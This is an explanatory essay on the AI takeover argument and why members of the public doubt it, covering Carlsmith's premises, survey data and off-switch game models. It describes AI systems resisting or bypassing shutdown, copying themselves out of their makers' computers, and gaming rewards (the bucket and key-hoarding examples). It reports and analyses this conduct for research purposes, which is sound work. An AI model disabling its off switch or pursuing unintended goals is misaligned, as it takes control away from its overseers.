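# Why people doubt AI takeover, and how public views of AI risk form

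## What is the AI takeover argument, and what does it assume?

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Researchers who worry about this call it an existential risk, a term that covers human extinction and any permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its own future. No takeover has happened, so the case for worry is an argument about systems that companies might build. Many people accept or reject its conclusion without having seen the full argument.

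Specialists disagree about how far to trust the AI takeover argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. He raised his estimate to above 10% in May 2022. According to *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied AI risk for two decades, MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the leading defences of one central premise fail. Non-specialists (people who do not research AI or AI safety, whatever their education) share many of the specialists' doubts, but scholars have rarely developed those doubts in detail. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda,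 Uuk and colleagues (2025) found plenty of sceptics in newspapers, blogs and social media but very few in academic journals.

### The argument in five steps

Carlsmith's version of the argument has six premises. The same reasoning can be stated in five steps, each of which depends on how developers design or train the system.

| Step | What it assumes about design or training |
|---|---|
| 1. Developers build very capable AI. | Some affordable method of training produces systems that beat the best people at tasks that bring power. |
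| 2. The AI acts as an agent. | Developers set the system up to plan and act towards a goal, or training for hard tasks has that effect anyway. |
| 3. Its goals differ from what its makers intended. | Training shapes goals indirectly, and developers cannot inspect the result well enough to catch the error. |
| 4. Most such goals favour keeping power and avoiding shutdown. | The goal reaches into the future, the system can foresee the effects of a shutdown, and training has given it no other values strong enough to hold it back. |
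| 5. People fail to stop it. | The system has enough access to networks, money or machines to act, and its makers' safeguards do not hold. |

Carlsmith's report uses "very capable" in a fairly modest sense. A system qualifies if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. It need not be a superintelligence, meaning a system far better than people at nearly everything, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. Other versions of the argument assume more. The one that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct includes an intelligence explosion, in which a system improves its own design, gets better at improving it, and soon far surpasses people. Finding this implausible is a good reason to reject that version, but not Carlsmith's.

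### Agents and tools

An agent is a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of a goal. For example, a person planning a trip to New York books a flight, rechecks the departure time, and gets up early to pack. A tool, such as a pocket calculator, does a task when someone asks and pursues nothing beyond it. Carlsmith defines agency as making and carrying out plans using a model of the world. This definition excludes thermostats. It also excludes a text model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless the model chooses its words to advance an objective.

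The line between tools and agents is blurry. On Carlsmith's definition, a system can plan as an agent during a task and have no goal once the task is over, so a product can look like a tool to its user and still work as an agent while it does the job. The takeover argument also requires more than planning. AlphaGo plans its moves in the board game Go, but it models only the game, so it has no way to represent what would happen if someone switched it off.

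*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) leaves open whether a very capable system must be an agent, but adds that people will probably choose to build agents anyway. Carlsmith sees considerations on both sides. Translating languages and classifying proteins seem to need no agency, and an economy might run mostly on specialised systems of that sort. But agents are useful, and training for difficult work may produce them even if nobody intends it. MIRI makes the stronger claim that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same thing as goal-directed behaviour, which requires no feelings. The chess program Stockfish, for example, pursues a win relentlessly and changes its tactics whenever an opponent blocks them. The takeover argument needs only the weaker claim that people will probably build agents, which is easier to believe because companies now build and sell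 them on purpose.

### Goals that nobody intended

A misaligned goal is one that an AI system pursues but its makers did not intend. In one example Thorstad collects, designers mistakenly rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, the task was sensible, but the agent learned an unintended goal. While learning to open chests with keys, it came to treat collecting keys as a goal, and in surroundings full of keys it kept gathering them and ignored the chests.

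MIRI considers failures like the key-collecting one the more basic problem, because developers no longer write down a system's goals. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can work out a goal from the numbers afterwards. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) relays an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and its president. Evolution favoured people who sought energy-rich food, but it did so by giving them a taste for sugar, and their descendants invented sucralose, a sweetener that provides no energy.

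Thorstad replies that misalignment can be too small to matter. A system that cares slightly too much whether people drink green tea is misaligned but harms nobody. The takeover argument depends on systems that would pursue their goals even if humans lost control altogether, whereas many of the recorded failures come from very simple programs. He expects broad training to narrow such errors, and points out that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. MIRI answers that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values its developers wanted. That seems right, but it shows only that good answers are weak evidence of good goals, not that the goals are bad.

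### Why power would be useful

The argument that an AI with odd goals would behave dangerously rests on two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Similarly, you can't tell from a locksmith's skill whether he works for householders or burglars. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He offers the thesis against people who expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to drop such a goal. Because the thesis is only about what is possible, a person can fully accept it and still think that developers will rarely produce anything like the sand-counting AI in practice.

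Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same means, as people saving for a wedding or a boat both want money. For an AI system, these means would include staying switched on and gaining resources. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of a robot that picks whichever action leads to the most chess. It can't play chess once it is turned off, so it will try to prevent that, even without any fear of death. Omohundro added that it made no difference whether engineers built the system from neural networks or from anything else. But he defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, which is itself an assumption about design. Bostrom adds that the goal must extend some way into the future. A system whose only goal is to give its present answer has little reason to stay on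 or gain resources afterwards.

Thorstad separates three claims that writers often conflate: power would help with many goals, agents with many different goals would therefore pursue it, and they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Researchers have tried to link the claims with mathematical proofs about simplified agents, which Thorstad also finds inadequate. His bank example suggests that much depends on whether training leaves a system with other values strong enough to restrain it.

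The takeover argument does not assume that AI would be hostile to humans. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that most people bear orangutans no ill will, but people destroy the animals' habitat because they want the land.

The remaining question is whether people could stop the system. In the version that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, a superintelligence would anticipate any attempt to shut it down. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) objects that intelligence is not the same as power. Tighter security could keep a system from copying itself out of its maker's computers, and cheaper AI models could check its messages for signs of malice. How well such measures work depends on how much access people grant the system and how far its abilities exceed theirs. The five steps alone don't establish either.

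### Misuse, and sudden or gradual loss of control

Takeover differs from misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm. Swoboda and colleagues describe how researchers used an AI system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The system did this without having a misaligned goal. Takeover also differs from an ordinary accident. Carlsmith notes that radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid the clean-up, whereas the AI agents he has in mind would. Someone who is sure that AI has no goals of its own therefore has a reason to dismiss takeover, but not misuse.

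Takeover and extinction are also different outcomes. Swoboda and colleagues use "existential risk" to mean extinction because most of the public discussion is about extinction. Carlsmith's premises end in permanent disempowerment, which people could in principle survive.

In the older scenarios, AI systems seize control suddenly. Several recent authors describe a gradual loss of control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises two of these accounts. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, AI systems replace people in work, culture and government until institutions stop serving human interests and nobody can reverse the process. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. Neither scenario requires a single AI that plots a takeover, and in the first, people could agree to each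 handover without anyone having chosen the overall result.

These scenarios do depend on people continuing to go along with them. Jedlička objects that both papers include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline, such as political opposition and organised conflict, and that societies have seldom been so passive about new technology. This is a fair objection to any forecast of smooth decline, but it applies less to a sudden seizure of power, when people would have little time to organise. Carlsmith's argument is compatible with either a gradual or a sudden takeover, since he does not treat a rapid leap in ability, or one actor's dominance, as essential.

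### How the argument reached the public

The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In his best-known sentence, Good calls it the last invention that people need ever make, but Gizmodo pointed out that writers who quote him often drop his condition that the machine be "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control. Omohundro presented his chess robot example at a conference in Memphis in 2008. According to *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), his nine-year-old nephew could follow the logic, yet at some early lectures people in the audience stood up red in the face and shouted. Bostrom then gave the two theses their standard wording and brought the argument to more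 readers with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Many more people encountered the conclusion through a one-sentence statement that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published on 30 May 2023. The AI researcher David Krueger had proposed using a single sentence instead of a long letter. The *Statement on AI Risk* begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed. Pollsters have since asked the public about the statement. It gives no mechanism for extinction, so a signatory might have had in mind a takeover or an engineered pandemic. The signatures are good evidence that many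 experts take extinction from AI seriously, but much weaker evidence that they accept the five steps.

In September 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) brought the steps of the argument to general readers again. The book, a *New York Times* bestseller, calls for a halt to work on superintelligence. It includes a fictional takeover in which an AI system secretly copies itself out of its maker's computers and starts a pandemic. Kraus, reviewing the book that December, found it implausible that the system's makers would do no real safety testing and that nobody would suspect an AI had caused the pandemic.

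### Rejecting a step, or ranking the problem lower

The argument works only if every step holds, so a person can reject it by denying any one of them. Thorstad mentions some writers who doubt that anyone can build powerful enough systems by 2070, and others who would grant that AI might displace humanity but deny that this would be a catastrophe, for instance because they see no loss in people never being born. Partial doubts also add up. If someone gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%.

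If any step in this argument is false, the argument fails, but AI could still be dangerous in other ways. Even if AI remains a tool, people can misuse it or hand over decisions to it until they can no longer take them back.

A person can also accept all five steps and still put other problems first. They may see nothing useful to do about the danger yet, or think that harms people already suffer should come before harms that might arrive in decades. Kraus gives the usual reply, that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Carlsmith's report does not settle the question, because he sets aside both what could lower the risk and how such work compares with work on other issues. The signatories of the CAIS statement did rank the risk when they called it a global priority, which requires a premise beyond the five steps.

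## What reasons do people give for rejecting it?

A poll that offers only "agree" and "disagree" cannot show which step of the takeover argument a person rejects, or whether they have a step in mind. Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research organisation, asked a sample of Americans whether they agreed with the CAIS statement on AI, and 59% agreed while 26% disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (2023), its researchers tried to learn people's reasons by putting the statement to new people and asking them to explain their answers in their own words.

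### What survey respondents wrote

The second survey had 1,101 respondents, all American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. This time 31.2% disagreed, which gave the researchers 342 explanations to sort by theme. One researcher coded the answers, then another reviewed that coding and coded the answers again. An answer could fall under several themes. The percentages in the table are shares of the people who disagreed, not of everyone surveyed, and the last column compares each theme with the five steps of the takeover argument.

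| Theme | Share | One respondent's words | Bearing on the five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | "I think there are much more pressing issues than AI" | Compatible with all five |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown." | Denies the outcome without naming a step |
| Not yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon." | Denies step 1 (very capable AI), for now |
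| Control | 8.8% | "AI will always rely on humans." | Denies step 5 (people fail to stop it), and often step 2 (AI acts as an agent) |
| Benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced." | Compatible with all five |
| Not capable | 5.0% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness." | Denies step 1, 2 or 4 (a reason to keep power) |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" | Explains the fear away, without naming a step |
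| Not physical | 0.6% | "how it could possibly achieve it without a physical body" | Denies step 5 |

More than a third of these people wrote that something else mattered more. Many named pandemics and nuclear war, the two dangers in the statement, and many brought up climate change, which the statement leaves out. Of those below the median age of 30, 43.3% gave this sort of reason, compared with 27.8% of those above it. Rethink Priorities found this gap while looking for any differences between groups, so it needs confirming in a larger sample, but it would make sense if younger people care more about the climate.

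The most common pair of themes was "other priorities" and "not yet", which 7.9% of respondents combined. The two fit together because people can easily rank a danger that has not arrived below one that has. One person wrote that environmental change would "make us extinct way way sooner" than AI could begin to try.

Some people who ruled out extinction still worried about AI. One was more afraid of governments using it on their own citizens than of any rogue system, and another wanted careful monitoring to prevent bad effects. These people reject takeover but accept that misuse is a risk, and a poll would count them alongside someone who thinks AI is harmless.

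Only 8.8% of the people who disagreed with the CAIS statement mentioned AI's benefits, even though 48% of respondents in another Rethink Priorities survey leaned towards thinking that AI would do more good than harm, and 31% leaned the other way. Of those who mentioned benefits, some thought the danger was real but manageable, some expected the good to outweigh the harm, and some simply disliked the pessimism.

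Very few people gave reasons that depend on how an AI system works, and those reasons fall under three themes. "Control" covers the idea that a machine does only what people program it to do, "not capable" the idea that it lacks the intelligence, feelings or will to cause harm, and "not physical" the idea that it has no body to act with. Together, they account for at most 14.4% of the people who disagreed, or between 4% and 5% of everyone surveyed. The true total is slightly lower, because at least one answer counts under both "control" and "not physical". That respondent thought that AI could take over only if someone gave it a physical presence, and that companies obviously control their systems because they can filter out illegal or sexual content.

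That total may seem surprisingly small to readers who know the specialists' debate, with its long arguments about goals, agency and shutdown. About one in twenty of these people objected that a machine would need consciousness or emotion to be dangerous, so even conclusive proof that it doesn't would not address the reasons the rest gave.

### How far to trust the percentages

The 14.4% reflects only what people wrote, though, which may not be all they believe. The coders went by the literal content of each answer. For instance, they would not have counted "AI is nothing to worry about" as a denial of extinction, because it does not mention extinction. Answers in other categories can therefore also rest on assumptions about design, and some visibly do. One person in the "not yet" group wrote that AI is "not intelligent enough to actually make its own decisions", which is a claim about agency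 as much as timing. Another, in the "not extinction" group, called AI a tool that can be used for harm. If an interviewer had asked all 342 people directly whether AI could have goals of its own, far more than 14.4% might have said no, but we can't tell how many from the survey.

Unstated premises matter most for the "not yet" reason. Many respondents reasoned that because AI could not cause extinction at the time, nobody needed to worry yet. That conclusion needs at least two more premises, that AI will not become capable of it soon and that people will have time to respond once it does. The respondents may well believe both, but they didn't say so, and nobody could ask them in a written survey.

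The wording of the statement also affects the largest theme. It places AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, which could mean that the three risks are equally serious, that they are similar kinds of risk, or only that AI belongs somewhere on the list. Someone who reads it the first way can disagree and still want governments to reduce the danger. One respondent, who only "somewhat" disagreed, thought it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war". So part of the 36% reflects objections to the comparison. To find out how much, researchers would have to show some people the statement with the comparison and others the statement without it. Rethink Priorities recommended this kind of experiment.

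The sample was small, and the researchers did not weight it to match the American population, so the 31.2% is not good evidence of a rise from the first survey's 26%. "Other priorities" is probably the most common reason, at least among people like these, since it leads by a wide margin. "Not extinction" and "not yet" differ by only about six people, so another sample could easily reverse their order. The small themes are also uncertain, since "not capable" rests on about 17 people, "science fiction" on about ten, and "not physical" on two.

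Another problem is that people explain their opinions after forming them. Rethink Priorities warns that some of the stated reasons may be rationalisations, and that a person might still disagree for another reason after their objection is answered.

Finally, these people were judging the AI of 2023. One cited the failure of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation properly. Another wrote that AI was "just taking information and rewriting it", which poorly describes the agents that companies now sell. "Not yet" is the theme most likely to have become less common since then. "Other priorities" is less likely to have declined, because a person can watch AI improve for years and still think climate change is worse.

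### Objections in print

Published sceptics raise a wider range of objections than the survey respondents did. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects these objections from interviews, essays and news articles, mostly by or about researchers and well-known commentators. It distinguishes denial, which dismisses the danger altogether, from scepticism, which accepts some danger but doubts its extent. By that definition, many of the survey respondents are sceptics, not deniers, including those who wanted AI monitored.

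Two of their categories closely match the survey: claims that dangerous AI is too far off to work on now, and claims that something else should come first. The second category mixes two complaints that a person could hold separately. Some critics say that AI already does harm, through biased algorithms, surveillance and lost jobs, and that worrying about future systems distracts from this harm. Others say that war, climate change or pandemics matter more than AI of any kind.

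Other categories have almost no counterpart in the survey. In one, the sceptics argue that nobody can usefully prepare for a machine with intelligence or consciousness because nobody yet understands either. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing safety mechanisms for such a machine to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. This is an objection to starting safety research, so someone who had never considered doing any would be unlikely to think of it.

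Other sceptics argue that AI takeover is impossible. Some doubt that anyone can build a superintelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker finds the takeover scenarios absurd because they require people to be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require the AI to be brilliant, yet cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. One survey respondent raised a similar objection, unable to see why people wouldn't just shut off the computer running a dangerous AI. Pinker, however, is responding to particular scenarios he has read.

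A catalogue like this shows which objections exist, but not how common they are. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also oppose the objections they list, and sort them by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", so they treat each one as an error before weighing it. This can give odd results. They quote Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, as someone too relaxed about timing. He put the chance of things going well by default at 90%, which leaves a 10% chance of things going badly. That is close to the estimate of Carlsmith, one of the takeover argument's main defenders. The list also includes claims that aren't about takeover. Its impossibility category includes predictions that AI will not put everyone out of work, which a person could believe while accepting all five steps.

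### Arguments taken apart premise by premise

Sorting objections by theme discards the reasoning that connects them, which Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to preserve in *Why They Disagree*. They studied the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, whose interviews often last two or three hours and whose guests include many AI researchers and technology executives. They used several language models to break down what each guest said about AI into conclusions and the chain of premises supporting each one.

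The models label every premise as one of five types:

- **Factual:** how things are or have been.
- **Forecast:** how things will be.
- **Causal:** what leads to what.
- **Definitional:** what a word covers.
- **Evaluative:** what is good or bad.

They also fill in premises that the guest needed but did not state, on the assumption that the guest was coherent. About 76% of the conclusions needed at least one such addition. This is a weakness as well as a strength, since assuming coherence may make an argument tidier than it was. Two human coders checked the extracted chains for a sample of thirty speakers.

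The episodes yielded 1,943 conclusions about AI, of which 209 concerned existential risk. Of those, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all, and classified the conclusions as contradictory in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% when the topic was jobs. For each contradictory pair, the models then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled their other differences.

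On average, about 40% of the root disagreements over existential risk were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about facts, 11% about values and 4% about definitions. The share for facts is low given that nearly 39% of the premises the speakers in these pairs relied on were factual. The two sides mostly accept each other's account of the present but disagree about what will follow from it. Values mattered much more when guests discussed AI companions, where people disagreed about what counts as real human connection.

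Yann LeCun, a prominent computer scientist and an optimist on this question, makes a good example. When Koçak and colleagues compared him with Yampolskiy, the co-author of the taxonomy, they found that the two men agree about the current state of the technology and both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will become capable and whether people could recover from a failure. In an earlier version of the paper, the models laid out LeCun's case against sudden takeover in twelve premises, which come down to this:

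1. Human-level AI needs separate advances in memory, reasoning, planning and modelling the world, so it will arrive gradually.
2. Gradual progress gives people time to develop safety measures.
3. Intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and designers can control how an AI behaves.
4. Engineers made jet engines safe through decades of small improvements, and AI will go the same way.
5. Takeover scenarios assume a sudden arrival and a drive to dominate. Both assumptions are false, so the scenarios are implausible.

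According to the models, LeCun left four of the twelve premises in his argument unstated, and the argument depends heavily on them. Three of these are that AI safety will develop as safety did in other complex technologies, that gradual progress leaves enough time, and that takeover scenarios assume intelligence leads to domination. Some scenarios may assume this, but Carlsmith's relies on instrumental convergence instead, and it doesn't need a sudden leap either. Koçak and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether premises are true, but their method helps people who want to judge by identifying the unstated ones.

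The researchers first tried the method on five guests, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. When the models compared his argument with Yudkowsky's, one point of conflict was whether the case for AI risk is coherent and whether any evidence could prove it false. This fitted none of the five types neatly, but the researchers filed it under "evaluative", presumably because it concerns the standards a good argument should meet.

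Two speakers in the collection develop a complaint of this kind at more length. They argue that doom scenarios depend on unknown mechanisms or credit machines with intentions that machines cannot have, and that such claims contradict themselves and could not be refuted by any evidence. Nobody can put a number on AI doom, they say, because a valid probability requires past cases and a known mechanism. Apart from the remark about intentions, they are objecting to any forecast of a catastrophe that has never happened, rather than to any of the five steps. But if nobody can assign takeover a probability, the same reasoning also rules out calling it improbable.

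### How commentators differ from survey respondents

Koçak and colleagues also sorted the optimists' arguments about existential risk by theme, which allows a rough comparison with the survey. Only five of the 101 optimistic chains in their catalogue rest on the claim that other catastrophes outweigh AI, while 36% of the survey's dissenters gave this kind of reason.

The largest group, with 29 chains, is about whether people can engineer an AI's motives and keep it under control. In six of those chains, the argument is that AI has no motive to threaten anyone because, unlike humans, it did not evolve. In a further eight, which the catalogue lists under misuse, the argument is that AI is a tool with no will of its own, so all the danger comes from the people directing it. About a third of the optimists' arguments seem to depend on how the system is built, though not every chain in the large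 group does. In the survey, the share for the corresponding themes was at most a seventh.

Objections about timing are about equally common in both groups. Ten chains are based on the claim that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and eleven more are based on other obstacles, such as the years it takes to build enough computing hardware. Together they make up about a fifth of the catalogue, and 21.6% of respondents wrote "not yet".

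The commentators describe much larger benefits than the survey respondents do. Twenty chains concern AI's value for survival, and in six of them a very advanced AI rescues humanity from nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change. In others, machines carry life to new planets. Survey respondents who mentioned benefits mostly wrote in general terms that AI was useful or worth embracing, although one suggested that it might improve humanity's chances of survival.

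Some of these differences come from how the researchers collected the arguments. Podcast guests had hours to talk and a host who pressed them for reasons, whereas Rethink Priorities asked for a brief description. The guests were also an unusual group. In the earlier version of the podcast study, academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of those who discussed AI risk, and about 88% were men. One guest can also supply several chains, so the number of chains is not the number of guests.

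The wording of the CAIS statement could explain much of the gap on priorities, because a sentence that ranks AI beside other dangers is bound to draw replies about ranking. It is less obvious why so few respondents mentioned control or motives when they could write whatever they liked, but the most likely reason is that the statement doesn't say how AI would cause extinction. LeCun and Pinker knew the takeover argument and were replying to its parts, while most survey respondents saw a single sentence about extinction that made no claims about agents, goals or shutdown for them to reject.

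## Could people not just control AI or switch it off?

Engineers build AI systems, run them on machines that need electricity, and decide what those machines connect to. Four common objections to the takeover argument start from these facts. They are that AI does only what people program it to do, that people can always unplug it, that it has no body, and that takeover stories give intelligence magical powers. Each objection is right about some systems, but whether it is right about a very capable AI agent depends on how developers build the agent and what they give it access to.

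### "AI does only what it is programmed to do"

The best case for this objection is that AI runs on the same kind of computer as ordinary software, such as a payroll program. The program pays staff on the last Friday of the month because a programmer wrote code to do that, and if it pays someone twice, another programmer can find the faulty line and correct it. By the same reasoning, the processor running an AI carries out its instructions exactly and can't add a plan of its own, so if the AI tried to take over, someone must have told it to.

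That conclusion follows only if people write the rules that produce the system's behaviour. To build a spam filter in this way, a programmer might write that any message from an unknown sender containing the word "lottery" goes in the junk folder. The alternative is to train a neural network, a large collection of numbers that together turn an input, such as an email, into an output, such as "spam". Training works roughly like this:

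1. Developers collect emails that people have already sorted into spam and not spam.
2. The network starts with random numbers, so its first guesses are useless.
3. After each guess, the training program measures the error and works out which way to nudge each number to make the error smaller.
4. It makes those tiny changes and repeats the process, often millions of times.

The finished filter may work very well, but nobody wrote the rule it follows, and its developers may be unable to state it. Companies train the models inside AI agents in a similar way, on far more text and then on graded attempts at tasks. Programmers wrote the training program, and the computer follows it exactly. So the objection is correct about the computer's arithmetic, but nobody can predict from that how the trained agent will behave.

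Developers can check a hand-written rule by reading the code as well as testing it, but they depend on tests and monitoring to check a trained habit. In its safety overview for the model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that it "trained in the ability" to refuse more requests from users it considers high-risk. The company retries tricks that worked in the past to make sure the model resists them. It also monitors what the model does, including its written reasoning.

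Developers still have a great deal of influence over a trained system, but how much depends on whether its training carries over to new situations. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) discusses a mathematical argument about this by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that training determines how an AI behaves only in the situations it encountered, and that every goal consistent with its training is equally likely. In a new situation, an AI may have one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, so most of those goals would favour carrying on.

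Thorstad finds it implausible that all these goals are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal will walk past an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one before, and almost regardless of how many other things they could do with it. Similarly, language models learn general ideas such as theft and apply them to new cases. He is probably right that training usually carries over, since the models would be of little use otherwise. But the takeover argument is about rare failures with very high stakes, which could still happen.

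Programmers also surround trained models with ordinary code. A line that blocks any payment without a manager's approval works just as the payroll program does, and the objection holds for that line unless the AI can get around it. But even when a system consists entirely of written rules, people can write the wrong ones. Swoboda and colleagues cite critics who expect AI to cause serious harm by doing what people told it to do instead of what they should have told it to do.

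### "We can always unplug it"

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines under control by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn off the computers if an AI tried to wipe them out. This is a strong objection because advanced AI needs data centres, which use enormous amounts of electricity and are owned, guarded and maintained by people.

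The objection assumes that people can find the machines the AI runs on, that they learn of the danger in time, and that the AI does nothing to stop them. These assumptions hold for a chatbot that runs on one company's servers and does nothing between questions. They may not hold for an agent whose goal gives it a reason to stay on, if it can copy itself to other machines or hide what it is doing.

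Whether an AI would leave its off switch alone depends partly on what it is trying to achieve and how sure it is of what that requires. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and an AI. The AI has a plan that could be good or bad for the human. It can bypass the off switch and carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or tell the human about the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets the plan go ahead or switches the AI off. The AI's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

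Suppose the AI estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. On average, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the AI waits for a human who always chooses correctly, the human will allow the plan if it is good and block it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The AI therefore does best by deferring to the human, even without a rule telling it to obey.

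Real people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly 20% of the time, a good plan goes ahead only 80% of the time, which adds 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8. A bad plan goes ahead 20% of the time, which subtracts 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 1.6. Waiting is then worth 3.2, which is still the best option. But an AI that is certain its plan is worth +10 prefers to act, because it gets 10 by acting and only 0.8 × 10 = 8 by waiting.

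The table gives these results along with a few others, with the best option in bold.

| AI's confidence that the plan is good | How often the human errs | Act at once | Switch itself off | Wait for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Never | −2 | 0 | **6** |
| 60% | 20% | −2 | 0 | **3.2** |
| 60% | 50% | −2 | **0** | −1 |
| 95% | 20% | **8.5** | 0 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 20% | **10** | 0 | 8 |
| 100% | Never | **10** | 0 | **10** |

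Waiting for the human's answer is valuable because the AI can learn from it. If the human errs half the time, the answer is no better than a coin toss, and the AI would do better to switch itself off than to ask. An AI that is already sure learns nothing from the answer and can only lose from the human's mistakes. If the human errs 20% of the time, the AI in this example does better to bypass the switch once it is more than about 89% confident. Bypassing the switch can be the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

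They proved that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the AI thinks its plan could turn out well or badly. For humans who err, they used one model of mistakes, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to other patterns of error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also found that, with an imperfect human, an AI will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But developers can't just make an AI as uncertain as possible, because an AI with no idea what people want is useless to them.

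### What the off-switch game assumes

The AI in the game wants what is best for the human, but people who argue that AI could take over doubt that real AI will. Suppose an AI values its plan at 10 whatever the human wants, and sees a 40% chance that the human will block it. Waiting for the human's answer has an expected value of 6 to this AI, while acting without it is worth 10. The answer would reveal what the human wants, but the AI has no use for that information. The game therefore gives developers a reason to build AI that cares about human wishes and is unsure what they are, but no reason to think that training will produce such an AI.

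The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an AI may do best to bypass even a perfectly rational human whose goals it shares. In the paper's example, an AI is helping a user delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which system the deletion code was written for. Code for the old system is worth +3 if it matches the computer's system and −1 if it doesn't. Code for the new system is worth +5 if it matches and −5 if it doesn't, because it then crashes the computer.

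If the AI always asks first, the user should say yes only on the new system, and the average result is 1. If the AI runs the old-system code without asking and asks only about the new-system code, the average rises to 1.75. The problem disappears if the AI can tell the user everything it knows, because it can then leave the decision to the user. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the user somewhat more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the AI defer less. This matters for very capable AI, which might know a great deal that its overseers don't.

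The game also leaves out other complications. The AI loses nothing by asking, the choice comes only once, and the human's answer is the AI's only evidence about whether the plan is good. If an AI had other sources of evidence, it might disable the switch first, learn more, and then decide for itself whether to stop.

An AI might also stop because someone asks it to. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an AI that expects to do better by staying on will try to prevent anyone from pressing its off switch. Thorstad replies that the theorem describes what the AI prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told. An urgent request to stop is also evidence that something is going badly wrong, and an AI that cared about people would take it seriously.

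This reply, like the off-switch game, depends on the AI caring about people at least a little. Thornley argues that it is hard to make an AI that always does what people want. Thorstad thinks that falls far short of showing that an AI would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He compares it to his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him. The two disagree about how much concern for people training will reliably produce, and neither the theorem nor the dog analogy settles that question.

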